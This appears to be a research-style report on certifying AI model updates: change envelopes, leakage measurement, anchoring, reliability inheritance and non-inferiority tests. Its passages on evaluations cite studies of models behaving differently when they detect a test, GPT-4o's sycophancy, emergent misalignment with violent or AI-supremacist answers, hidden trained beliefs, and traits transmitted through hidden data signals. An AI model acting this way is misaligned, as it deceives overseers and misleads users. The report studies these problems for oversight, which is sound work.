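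| Agent and date of test | Areas it passed | Areas it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Revised Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Both agents failed on safety even though, in the exercises that the assessor's comments describe, they kept all aircraft the required distance apart. A controller should also issue instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responded slowly or the wind changed, and the assessor counted six occasions on which Hawk had not done this. A record of outcomes alone would have shown no errors. Six months without a bad refund could be just as misleading if the agent was approving claims without checking them and the customers happened to be honest. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*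 (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) makes the related point that certification sometimes has to consider why a system acted as well as what it did.

Human judgement also makes the exam less precise. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 recorded exercises, some by trainees and some by agents. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). That is far better than chance, but a borderline candidate could still pass with one instructor and fail with another. The instructors were at least as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees, which suggests that an examiner's methods can transfer even to a candidate that works quite differently.

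Hawk's second test was a sensibly broad example of requalification. The examiners graded all four areas again, although the developers had aimed their revisions at particular weaknesses. But the study describes only three exam exercises, so the developers apparently revised Hawk using feedback on the same exercises that later tested it. Some of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic. When a differences course fails the FAA's T3 test, the manufacturer repeats it with different pilots to avoid this problem. Every copy of the new Hawk has the same revisions, so the examiners can't switch to fresh candidates and have to change the exercises instead.

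### People and models as subjects of a check

A regulator that licenses 1,000 pilots must check each one, because one pilot's result doesn't show whether another is competent. Copies of a model with the same harness start out identical, so one thorough test covers them all, and that test can be far deeper than a check repeated for every pilot. An operator can run a scenario thousands of times, which is necessary because a model can respond differently to the same input. The operator can also restore the model to its original state after each attempt, so that practice has no effect, and run the current version on exactly the same cases as its replacement. But copies that keep their own memories will diverge, so the original test covers them less well over time.

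However, a fault also affects every copy. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, notes that variety among human operators gives some protection against fleet-wide failure. Lohn considers software standards the better fit for AI at present. Suppose that 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a certain kind of invoice. On average, ten will misread it, and the chance that all 1,000 will is practically zero. If 1,000 copies of one model share a single 1% chance, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no copy has the fault and a 1% chance that they all do. An update can introduce such a fault in every copy at once, which is a reason to install updates on a few copies first.

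A check of a person also relies on abilities that the examiner never tests. A pilot who handles an engine failure well can almost certainly read a sign, remember the start of a conversation and notice smoke. Human abilities tend to occur together in familiar combinations, so a short test supports a broad conclusion. The same inference is weaker for a model. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because a model can excel at the questions and still invent facts, flatter the user or behave unpredictably with real patients. This conclusion is awkward for a supporter of licensing and conflicts with the weight that Bergman's proposal gives to exam scores. The air traffic researchers faced a similar problem. They left out the part of the course on a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes, and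 they have yet to work out an equivalent for a machine.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

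Pilots always know when they are taking a check, but the check still tests skill, because knowing about it does not help a pilot who cannot land in a crosswind. That knowledge matters more for conduct, since a pilot who normally skips a checklist will probably read it aloud with an examiner on board. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found a similar effect in AI models, which took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, the more aware they were of being evaluated.

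A successor that is better than the incumbent at recognising tests may break fewer rules in the test but just as many at work, and the operator will mistake the difference for progress. The shop could reduce this risk by replaying real refund requests to both versions, with the same format and tools as in live work. It should also compare the successor's test results with its first few weeks of supervised refunds. If the agent follows the rules noticeably less often during those weeks than in the test, the test result is a poor basis for letting it work alone.

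## Whether an update changes only what its developer declares

The freighter pilot can skip landing practice because engineers can trace what a new cargo door affects, including the surrounding frames, the weight and the wiring. Someone may still overlook an affected part or choose not to mention it, but an inspector can check the drawings.

A developer can also list every difference between two versions of a neural network by subtracting the old parameters from the new ones. But the list has billions of entries, and none corresponds to a behaviour such as refusing late refunds. Each parameter contributes to answers on many subjects, so training on one subject changes parameters that the model also uses for others. The developer knows the purpose of the training but has to discover its effects by experiment.

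### Declared change envelopes

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a way to run that experiment. Before training, the developer commits to a "declared change envelope", a region of inputs where decisions may change, such as medical questions. The developer also publishes a hash of the region's description, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the description. This prevents the developer from redrawing the boundary later to include whatever changed. After training, the incumbent and the successor process the same sample of requests, and every decision that differs outside the region counts as leakage.

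Let E be the declared region, x a request, and d₀(x) and d₁(x) the decisions of the incumbent and the successor. Then:

- leakage = P(d₁(x) ≠ d₀(x) | x ∉ E), the share of requests outside the region on which the two versions disagree
- containment = P(x ∈ E | d₁(x) ≠ d₀(x)), the share of all disagreements that fall inside the region

Suppose the shop's refund agent handles 10,000 requests a month, including 1,000 claims for goods damaged in delivery. The supplier retrains the agent on damage claims and declares those claims as the region. The new version decides 300 of the 1,000 damage claims differently, and also 450 of the other 9,000 requests. Leakage is 450/9,000, or 5%, and containment is 300/750, or 40%. Most of the changes happened where the supplier had promised none, even though leakage was only 5%.

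The supplier must also report what share of traffic the declared region covers, because declaring every request would reduce leakage to zero and make the declaration useless.

The shop doesn't need to know which refunds were right, because the method only compares two versions. The drawback is that the method counts any change outside the region as leakage, even an improvement. Unlike the FAA's differences tables, it includes changes that nobody thought to list, as long as they occur in the sample. A fault like the one in MCAS, which appeared only after a sensor failed, would rarely occur in a sample of ordinary traffic.

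### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir measured leakage on six open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. As traffic, they used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, and they counted the option a model rated most probable as its decision. They made 256 variants by several methods, including reinforcement learning, direct editing of stored facts and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples).

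Three of the updates resemble what a company might ask for. One used 2,000 medical exam questions and another used 2,000 legal ones. The third taught the model a new rule, to file science and technology news with business news. The table shows the results for one common fine-tuning method. Its last column gives the leakage after anchoring, a remedy discussed below.

| Model and update | Region's share of traffic | Decisions changed inside the region | Leakage | Containment | Leakage with anchoring |
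|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 18.4% | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 11.1% | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, news rule | 8.9% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 18.4% | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 11.1% | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% | 3.1% |
| Llama, news rule | 8.9% | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% | 2.7% |

Some disagreement is noise from rounding. Rerunning each unchanged model with the requests grouped differently for processing changed 0.7% of Qwen's decisions and about 0.9% of Llama's. The leakage in the table is at least ten times as large as this noise.

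Across the medical, legal and news updates, only about 7 to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. If the changes had been scattered at random, the share inside the region would have equalled the region's share of traffic. The medical and legal updates beat that baseline. The news update barely beat it on Qwen and fell below it on Llama, so its declaration did not help predict where the model would change.

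Much of this change does not show in average accuracy. Outside the declared region, Qwen's medical update raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, but about 4.4% of decisions there went from wrong to right, 3.3% went from right to wrong, and 2.2% went from one wrong answer to another. A supervisor who had learned when to trust the old version would now be wrong in some of those cases, like the workers in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

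The news rule leaked because business was always option C in the training examples, and science and technology was always option D. The models partly learned to prefer C to D, and more than 80% of the answers that changed outside the news questions changed to C. Shuffling the options cut leakage to 7.9% on Qwen and 11.4% on Llama. The developer could have declared the news rule in good faith and still been wrong about what the update changed, because the examples also fitted a rule of preferring C to D.

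A developer can improve its declaration by doing a trial run of the update first. A description of the update's subject predicted which decisions outside that subject would change about as well as guessing, while a trial run with a quarter of the training predicted them well in seven of eight cases. But to keep leakage to 5%, the developer would still have had to declare 19 to 40% of all traffic as liable to change, which limits how useful the declaration is.

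### Anchoring the successor to the incumbent

Leakage was closely related to how far an update shifted the model's probabilities on requests outside the region. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, is a standard measure of this shift and is zero when the old and new probabilities are identical. Across the 256 variants, the rank correlation between leakage and average K was 0.94, where 1 would mean that they always rose together.

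Usama and Qadir also prove that a decision can change only if

K ≥ g²/2

where g is the gap between the incumbent's probabilities for its two best options. If the incumbent gives them 55% and 45%, g is 0.1 and a shift of 0.005 may be enough. At 95% and 5%, g is 0.9 and the shift must be at least 0.405, which is 81 times as large. Updates like the medical one therefore mostly changed close calls.

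Anchoring limits this shift directly. During training, the developer also gives the model ordinary requests, without correct answers, and penalises it for departing from the incumbent's probabilities:

total loss = loss on the new task + β × average K on the ordinary requests

A larger β keeps the updated model closer to the incumbent, but this also preserves the incumbent's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues used a similar penalty, but only on cases the incumbent had got right.

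More familiar remedies worked less well because they restrict something other than leakage. Scaling the update down to a quarter of its strength still left leakage of 4.4 to 7.5% and cut the news rule's effect by about half. A strong penalty on the training questions reduced leakage, but it also largely prevented the intended change, and the news rule almost disappeared. Anchoring on general chat text barely helped because the anchor requests need the same format as the decisions they are meant to protect.

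With suitable anchors, leakage fell to between 1.6 and 5.2%, and a stronger penalty reduced the worst case, Llama's medical update, to 2.5%. Anchoring also worked for reinforcement learning, for models of up to 72 billion parameters, and for retraining all of a model's parameters in small enough steps. It fell short on Mistral-7B, a model from a third developer.

Anchoring left the news rule's full effect in place, but on Qwen it reduced a medical gain of 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. It also suppresses useful side effects, such as the accuracy that medical training had added on other subjects.

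### What a leakage certificate guarantees

To certify that leakage is below 2%, an auditor must test enough requests that seeing no change is unlikely to be luck. If leakage were exactly 2%, the chance of seeing no change in 149 requests would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, just under 5%. An auditor who fixes that number in advance and sees no change can therefore certify the update with 95% confidence.

Operators tend to watch results as they arrive and stop when the numbers look good, which makes errors more likely. In a simulation, an ordinary statistical bound recalculated after every five requests passed a third of the updates whose leakage was exactly 2%. Usama and Qadir use tests that allow for continuous monitoring. When no changes are observed, one test needs 172 requests and a more flexible one needs 451.

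None of the six updates in the table qualified for even a 5% certificate without anchoring. With anchoring, and the stronger penalty where necessary, all six qualified after 200 to 1,750 requests. The researchers then retrained the anchored models and tested them on questions they had set aside, and all six passed again.

A low average can still hide a serious change in one group. In one experiment, the researchers taught Qwen 400 false facts while anchoring it. Overall leakage was 5.3%, but the model changed 89% of its answers to similar questions about other subjects. Similarly, if customers who pay by gift card made up 4% of the requests outside the region, a 5% limit would allow the refund agent to change every decision about them. The shop would need a separate certificate for any group it particularly wants to protect.

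#### Four updates in a row

Certificates for successive updates can be combined by adding their leakage. Among requests outside all the declared regions, the share on which the latest version differs from the original is at most this sum. Four updates with 5% leakage each give a limit of 20%. Twenty such updates give a limit of 100%, so the combined certificate no longer guarantees anything.

Usama and Qadir applied medical, legal, news and fact-editing updates in sequence. Without anchoring, the final version differed from the original outside the declared regions on 19.0% of requests for Qwen and 41.1% for Llama. Anchoring reduced these figures to 4.3% and 5.8%. For the anchored versions, adding up the certificates gave upper limits of 12.0% and 17.6%, while testing the final version directly against the original gave tighter limits of 5.2% and 6.8%. An operator can make this direct comparison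 if it keeps a copy of the version it came to trust. The FAA similarly wants a base aircraft that exposes accumulated changes.

Neither method covers requests inside a declared region, and each update can add another region. After enough updates, most of the agent's work could fall outside the guarantee. If earlier test results influenced which version the developer kept, the auditor also needs either fresh requests at each step or a much stricter test threshold.

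#### Why open-ended chat cannot pass

Usama and Qadir also gave the models 2,000 open-ended chat prompts and had another AI model judge whether two responses had the same substance. Without any update, regrouping the requests changed the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's responses and 11.4% of Llama's. This happens because a rounding difference can change one word early in a response, which then affects the rest. An unchanged model would therefore fail a 5% test, and so would any update. Unanchored updates changed 40 to 51% of responses, while most anchored ones came much closer to the rates caused by regrouping alone. Certification could cover only the change beyond those rates, but nobody has yet worked out how to do this.

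Short written answers lie in between. Reinforcement learning on maths problems raised the smallest model's maths score by 8.1 points, and leakage on multiple-choice questions was only 3.4%. But the training changed the substance of 36.3% of short factual answers, while noise alone changed 5.9%.

The shop could therefore seek a certificate for the agent's decision to approve, refuse or escalate a refund request, but not for the emails it writes to customers. Multi-step agent work is probably more like chat than multiple choice, because an early difference can affect everything that follows.

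### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI once released a ChatGPT update with an important effect that its tests had not covered. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

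The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The FAA warns its boards about the same kind of cumulative effect.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests, and the user trial was a poor way to find it because people often enjoy flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test and trial results and released it.

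A leakage certificate would not have caught the problem, because an update to a chatbot's general personality has no clear outside region and chat is too noisy. The expert testers came closest to catching it, using a method similar to the line-oriented flying in an FAA evaluation. OpenAI has since said that such judgements can block a release even when the metrics look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, but these will not find other unexpected traits. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that fixed benchmarks measure only what their designers chose to measure.

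### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws not disclosed to the user. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, recommending violence or asserting that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions it did so about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

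Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learned something about the assistant's apparent intentions as well as about code. The difference between the two insecure-code datasets would be easy to miss in a list of training data, since both contained the same flawed programs.

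*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so common. The original researchers had picked the eight questions because they produced interesting answers, and the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 new prompts and reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. But only two of twelve open models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. That pattern may be specific to insecure code, because Betley and colleagues cite other work in which bad medical, financial or sporting advice produced the effect in much smaller models.

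The two teams also disagree about whether stopping training early is a remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misbehaviour usually appeared after the model had learned most of its task. In five of seven cases, they could stop early enough to avoid it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues, who had followed a different model through training, doubted that this would be enough. Even where it works, the developer has to suspect the problem already and test for misbehaviour on unrelated subjects during training.

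The cause remains unsettled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, which makes the results hard to compare. The damage may be partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that it varied from question to question, and that the original model's internal activity on a question helped predict how badly the fine-tuned version would answer it.

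Reading the training data may not reveal the danger either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers. Researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, although a reviewer would have seen only harmless-looking numbers.

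Ordinary fine-tuning usually has much milder effects. After the medical update, Usama and Qadir's models changed only 1.4 to 2.1% of their decisions about refusing unsafe requests, compared with 0.3 to 1.0% from noise. An update can therefore change many everyday decisions without making the model malicious. But a test designed to find these common changes may miss rare, serious ones.

### Fine-tunes and new base models

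All these results concern updates to an existing model. Usama and Qadir's updates each had one purpose and used at most a few thousand examples, so a declaration such as "medical questions" is meaningful. Usama and Qadir did not test large rounds of further training with many purposes, such as those OpenAI used for GPT-4o.

A new base model is a harder case. Its developer trains it from scratch, often with a different design and different data, so none of its behaviour carries over automatically, and an honest declaration might have to cover all of it. The developer could train the new model to stay close to the old one's decisions, but that would give up some of the improvements that justified building it.

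The operator can still measure how often the two models disagree. The shop could declare in advance where it wants different decisions, perhaps in disputes that the old agent handled badly, and then run both models on last month's refund requests. A new base model would probably change too many decisions outside the declared area to qualify for a certificate, but the results would show the shop which kinds of request need closer testing. In aviation terms, the new model would fail the test of equivalence and need a fuller evaluation.

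An operator can't tell from the version number which case applies. A supplier may release a lightly fine-tuned model under a new name, or a heavily retrained one under the old name. Unless the supplier explains what it did, it is safer to assume the model is new.

### Could a comparison of model internals supply the list?

Researchers are developing methods, known as model diffing, that compare two models directly to find what changed. If these methods worked well enough, a developer could use them to list the differences instead of guessing which behaviours to test.

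One simple method compares the output scores of the old and new models. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run both models on ordinary web text, note which tokens' scores rose most at each point, and count how often each one recurs. A model fine-tuned on baking documents might score "cake" higher than the old model did, even in text about something else.

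They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards, and then trained to hide them. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, which is impressive for a search with no hints but would leave up to two thirds off the list. The entries are also hard to interpret. "Chocolate" was a clue to the belief that recipes score better if they include chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate, but an auditor could not infer that from the word alone. The results also depended on the choice of text. A belief about answers in Spanish appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

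Other methods examine the models' internal activity. A crosscoder learns a single set of features, or recurring patterns of activity, across two models, so that researchers can look for features found in only one of them. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report that existing versions perform poorly with narrow fine-tuning. Their modified version isolated the relevant changes in ten test models, all with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Finding a feature in the new model does not prove that the update put it there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as one of the challenges for these methods.

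For new base models, the most relevant work is *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026). The researchers compared models with different designs and found, for example, a feature in one that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. They had not known about this difference beforehand, so the method can reveal differences that nobody thought to test for. But most of the features it flagged did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some features that reflected real differences appeared in only some runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest the method could have flagged GPT-4o's flattery before release, though they did not test this. They recommend it as a first screening, followed by behavioural tests.

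Success on test models may also overstate how well these tools work in practice. Researchers usually plant a behaviour through narrow training, then check whether a tool helps to find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to behaviours that arise naturally, the kind an operator needs to know about after an update.

At present these methods can add entries to a list of differences, but they cannot show that the list is complete. They also require access to the model's parameters or its full output scores, which customers who use a model over the internet often lack. The supplier would then have to run the comparison and share the results, so the shop would depend on its supplier for the list, much as airlines depend on the manufacturer.

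## How much of the old version's record the new version can inherit

Even with a complete list of changed decisions, an operator would still not know how often the new version fails badly. Suppose the shop's refund agent has handled 30,000 requests without a severe failure, such as paying thousands of pounds to a fraudster. At 10,000 requests a month, this took three months. If the true rate of severe failures were 1 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean run would be

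0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A higher rate would make the run even less likely, so the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the requests resemble future ones, that someone would have noticed a severe failure, and that failures are independent. The last assumption is doubtful, because a gang that finds a weakness will exploit it repeatedly. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the result.

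If the supplier now replaces the model and the shop starts again, the shop needs another 30,000 clean tasks and another three months. Some proposals require starting again. *Recursive Governance* (2026) requires an operator to suspend an agent as soon as its model version changes and to reinstate it only after a full revalidation. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, similarly counts past use as evidence only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, find it understandable that people call this rule too harsh, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. But it is hard to decide how much to discount the old evidence.

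Some of the earlier work carries over in any case. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives as examples task definitions, reference standards, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. The shop can keep its definition of a severe failure and its collection of difficult requests. But claims about a model's outputs need new evidence after a material change, so the dispute is over the 30,000 successes.

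### Combining the old record with a belief about the new version

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what an old record is worth when people think the replacement is better. One of their examples is the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The old and new systems have the same requirements and operate in the same environment. The assessor holds two beliefs:

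- with probability 1 − α, the old system's failure rate is no higher than some limit p
- with probability c, the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's

A standard Bayesian analysis would also require a probability for every possible pair of failure rates, which nobody could justify. Littlewood and colleagues instead consider every set of probabilities that fits the two beliefs, and report the worst result. From the two beliefs alone, it follows that

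P(new failure rate ≤ p) ≥ c − α

If the shop is 95% confident in the old rate and 90% confident that the new version is no worse, it can be only 85% confident that the new rate is within the limit. To see why, imagine 100 equally likely possibilities. In five of them the old rate is above the limit, and in ten the new version is worse than the old. If these groups do not overlap, 15 possibilities are doubtful and 85 are left. The chance of exceeding the limit has tripled, from 5% to 15%. (Strictly, the 95% from the clean run describes the reliability of the test and is not a degree of belief. The two figures almost coincide if the shop began by treating every failure rate as equally likely.)

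In the doubtful cases, the bound allows for a new version that fails every time, but a few tests soon make that implausible. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 tasks and 90% confident that the new one is no worse.

| Successful tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
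| 10 | 0.513% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

No matter how many tests the new system passes, the figure never drops below the old limit of 0.1%, because the assessor hasn't expressed any belief that either system is better than that.

For the refund agent, the same formula gives a worst-case expected rate of about 1.6 in 10,000 after 1,000 clean tasks. With no inherited record, and every failure rate treated as equally likely at the start, the same tests would give an expected rate of about 10 in 10,000. The old record is therefore valuable if the 90% figure is sound.

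But an expected rate is an average, and further tests would not restore the shop's 95% confidence in the original limit. The 15% probability that the rate is above the limit might lie entirely on rates just above it, such as 1.01 in 10,000, which testing cannot practically distinguish from 1 in 10,000. The shop would need an old record that supports a stricter limit than the one it wants for the new version. If the old agent had handled 300,000 requests without a severe failure, the shop could be 95% confident that its rate was below 1 in 100,000. With the same 90% belief about the new version, about 13,500 tasks without a severe failure would then give 95% confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000. That is less than half the number needed without the old record.

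#### When inheritance backfires

A longer record can increase the testing required. Salako and colleagues apply similar mathematics to a self-driving car that has driven safely in one city and is about to start in another. As the car accumulates safe miles in the first city, the number required in the second can fall, even to zero, but eventually it rises without limit. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule out that the second city is dangerous for the car precisely if the first was very safe, and a very long safe record makes that possibility weigh more. The shop should therefore settle on its 90% after looking at the old agent's record, because an excellent agent is harder to match.

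An assessor may do better to ignore a weak record. In another example from Littlewood and colleagues, the old system's expected failure rate was about 1 in 1,000, and the assessor was 90% confident that the new one was no worse. The new system needed 100,000 successful runs to reach an expected rate of 1.14 in 10,000. The standard formula, which ignores the old system, requires 40,394 runs to show with 99% confidence that the rate is below the same figure. This comparison is rough because the two methods support different kinds of claim.

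Giving the new version the same probabilities as the old one is also a mistake, even if the shop is certain that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. If the new agent has the same two possible rates, 100 clean tasks practically rule out the higher one, and the expected rate drops to about 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the update would have reduced a failure rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 but left a rate of 1 in 10,000 unchanged. The tests are less likely to expose the reduced rate. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 100 has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, so the expected rate after the same tests is about 28 in 10,000.

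### What could justify the 90%

Littlewood and colleagues leave the assessor to estimate the probability that the new version is no worse, and they knew of no case in which anyone had quantified it. The best justification for believing the new version is no worse is that the change can only remove failures. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. The shop could do something similar by holding every refund above £500 for approval without changing the model. Some doubt would remain, since the agent might respond by splitting a large refund into several small ones.

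A bug fix is weaker evidence. Programmers improve a program more often than they make it worse, so Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure. Using 50% instead of 90% would lower the shop's confidence in the new rate from 85% to 45%. For a new model, the shop may know only that the supplier's models tend to improve, and this one could be an exception.

Evidence about that general trend is mixed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years to mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, each five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, introduced faults in the tools, and asked the models how confident they were in their work.

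Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Models that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and the smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as the larger ones. The newest models did break far fewer rules, which matters more to the shop than whether they take the same steps each time. The most common violation was still an incorrect charge or refund.

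These results give some reason to expect fewer violations from a newer model, but they cannot establish a rate of 1 in 10,000. Even if a model had completed all 130 customer service runs without a severe failure, this would show only that its severe failure rate was below about 2.3%. The runs also consisted of 26 tasks repeated five times each, which provides less information than 130 different tasks would.

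*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to assume that each generation of a model improves on the last. It compared three generations from each of four families of open models on five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Between consecutive generations, scores fell in 47.5% of the comparisons and moved by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 in a simulation with no real change. Qwen's score on a truthfulness test dropped from 51.3% to 24.7% between consecutive generations. The results are weak evidence about a leading supplier's agents, because the models had at most 12 billion parameters and the researchers had adapted four of the five tests. They do show that a newer version number alone cannot justify 90%.

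The shop could look at its own history of upgrades instead. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next result from earlier ones, eight upgrades without a decline would give a 90% chance that the ninth is no worse. But the shop would have to know that none of the eight had made severe failures more common, which would be hard to establish without tens of thousands of tasks per version.

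### Using the decisions that stayed the same

The shop can avoid judging whether the new version is better by comparing the two versions' decisions. If both make the same decision on a request, the new version can fail only where the old one did. Any additional failures must come from changed decisions, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of decisions changed

Balachandran (2026) proves a general form of this rule in *Pay Only for Disagreement*. It applies wherever the decision alone determines whether there is a failure. This is true of approving or refusing a refund, but not of writing an email whose tone also matters.

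The rule is nearly useless for rare failures when many decisions change. If the old version fails 1 time in 10,000 and 5% of decisions change, the new version could fail as many as 501 times in 10,000. An operator who accepts a 5% limit on changed decisions therefore learns almost nothing about the rate of severe failures. A leakage certificate is even less informative because it leaves out changes inside the declared region.

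To keep the new rate below 2 in 10,000, the shop would need to show that at most 1 decision in 10,000 had changed. Even an unchanged model would fail this test, because rounding alone can change 70 decisions in 10,000, as it did for Qwen.

#### Replaying the old requests

The limit is so loose because it counts every changed decision as a possible severe failure. The shop can get a tighter limit by reviewing those decisions. Suppose it kept all 30,000 requests and now runs the new version on them. If 5% of the decisions change, 28,500 stay the same, and the shop already knows that none of these was a severe failure. An employee reviews the other 1,500. If none of those is a severe failure either, the new version has 30,000 decisions without a severe failure, and the shop regains its 95% confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000 without waiting three months.

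This is the most useful kind of inheritance, because it requires no belief that the new version is better. It has conditions, however:

- Someone must have checked the old decisions properly. An absence of complaints is not enough.
- The supplier and the shop must not have used these requests to train, adjust or choose the new version.
- The replay must reproduce the job. A refund decision based on a fixed file is easy to replay, but if the agent questions the customer, a different question would have led to a different conversation.
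- The old requests must still be typical. They contain no examples of a fraud that criminals invented last week.

If the review finds a severe failure, the shop no longer has a clean run. Correcting that case and replaying the same requests would not restore it.

### Finding no harm and showing non-inferiority

Ordinary mistakes, such as refusing a valid claim, are common enough to measure directly, so the two versions can be tested and compared. In a non-inferiority test, the new version passes only if the evidence shows that any decline is smaller than a margin set in advance. If the new version were instead approved unless it did significantly worse than the old one, a worse version would be more likely to pass a smaller test, because small tests can miss large declines.

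The two rules use the same measurements in opposite ways. Let D be the measured change in accuracy, m the statistical margin of error and ε (epsilon) the largest acceptable decline:

- no detected harm: approve if D + m ≥ −ε
- non-inferiority: approve if D − m ≥ −ε

A less precise test has a larger m, which makes the first rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority rule harder. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an update that lowers the score by 20 points when the acceptable decline is 5. If the test is small enough to have a standard error of 10 points, the first rule approves the update about 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule approves it less than 0.1% of the time.

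They also ran a simulation in which an update had to be acceptable for each of several groups of users. The update improved the score for every group except one, whose score fell slightly more than the permitted 0.02. With 32 groups and 512 test examples for each, they repeated the test 20,000 times:

| Rule for releasing the update | Harmful updates released |
|---|---|
| No statistically significant harm in any group | 99.7% |
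| Measured decline within the limit in every group | 40.9% |
| Non-inferiority shown in every group | 2.6% |

The size of the contrast partly reflects the study's design. The harmful decline was 0.022, only 0.002 over the limit, so most of these releases would have done little more damage than the shop had agreed to accept. The direction of the effect matters more. The no-harm rule released 92.7% of the harmful updates with a single group, and a larger share as the researchers added groups. Analysts who make many comparisons usually require stronger evidence for each one to avoid false alarms, and here that made real harm harder to detect. The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction, because a harmful update has to pass in every group, including the one it harms.

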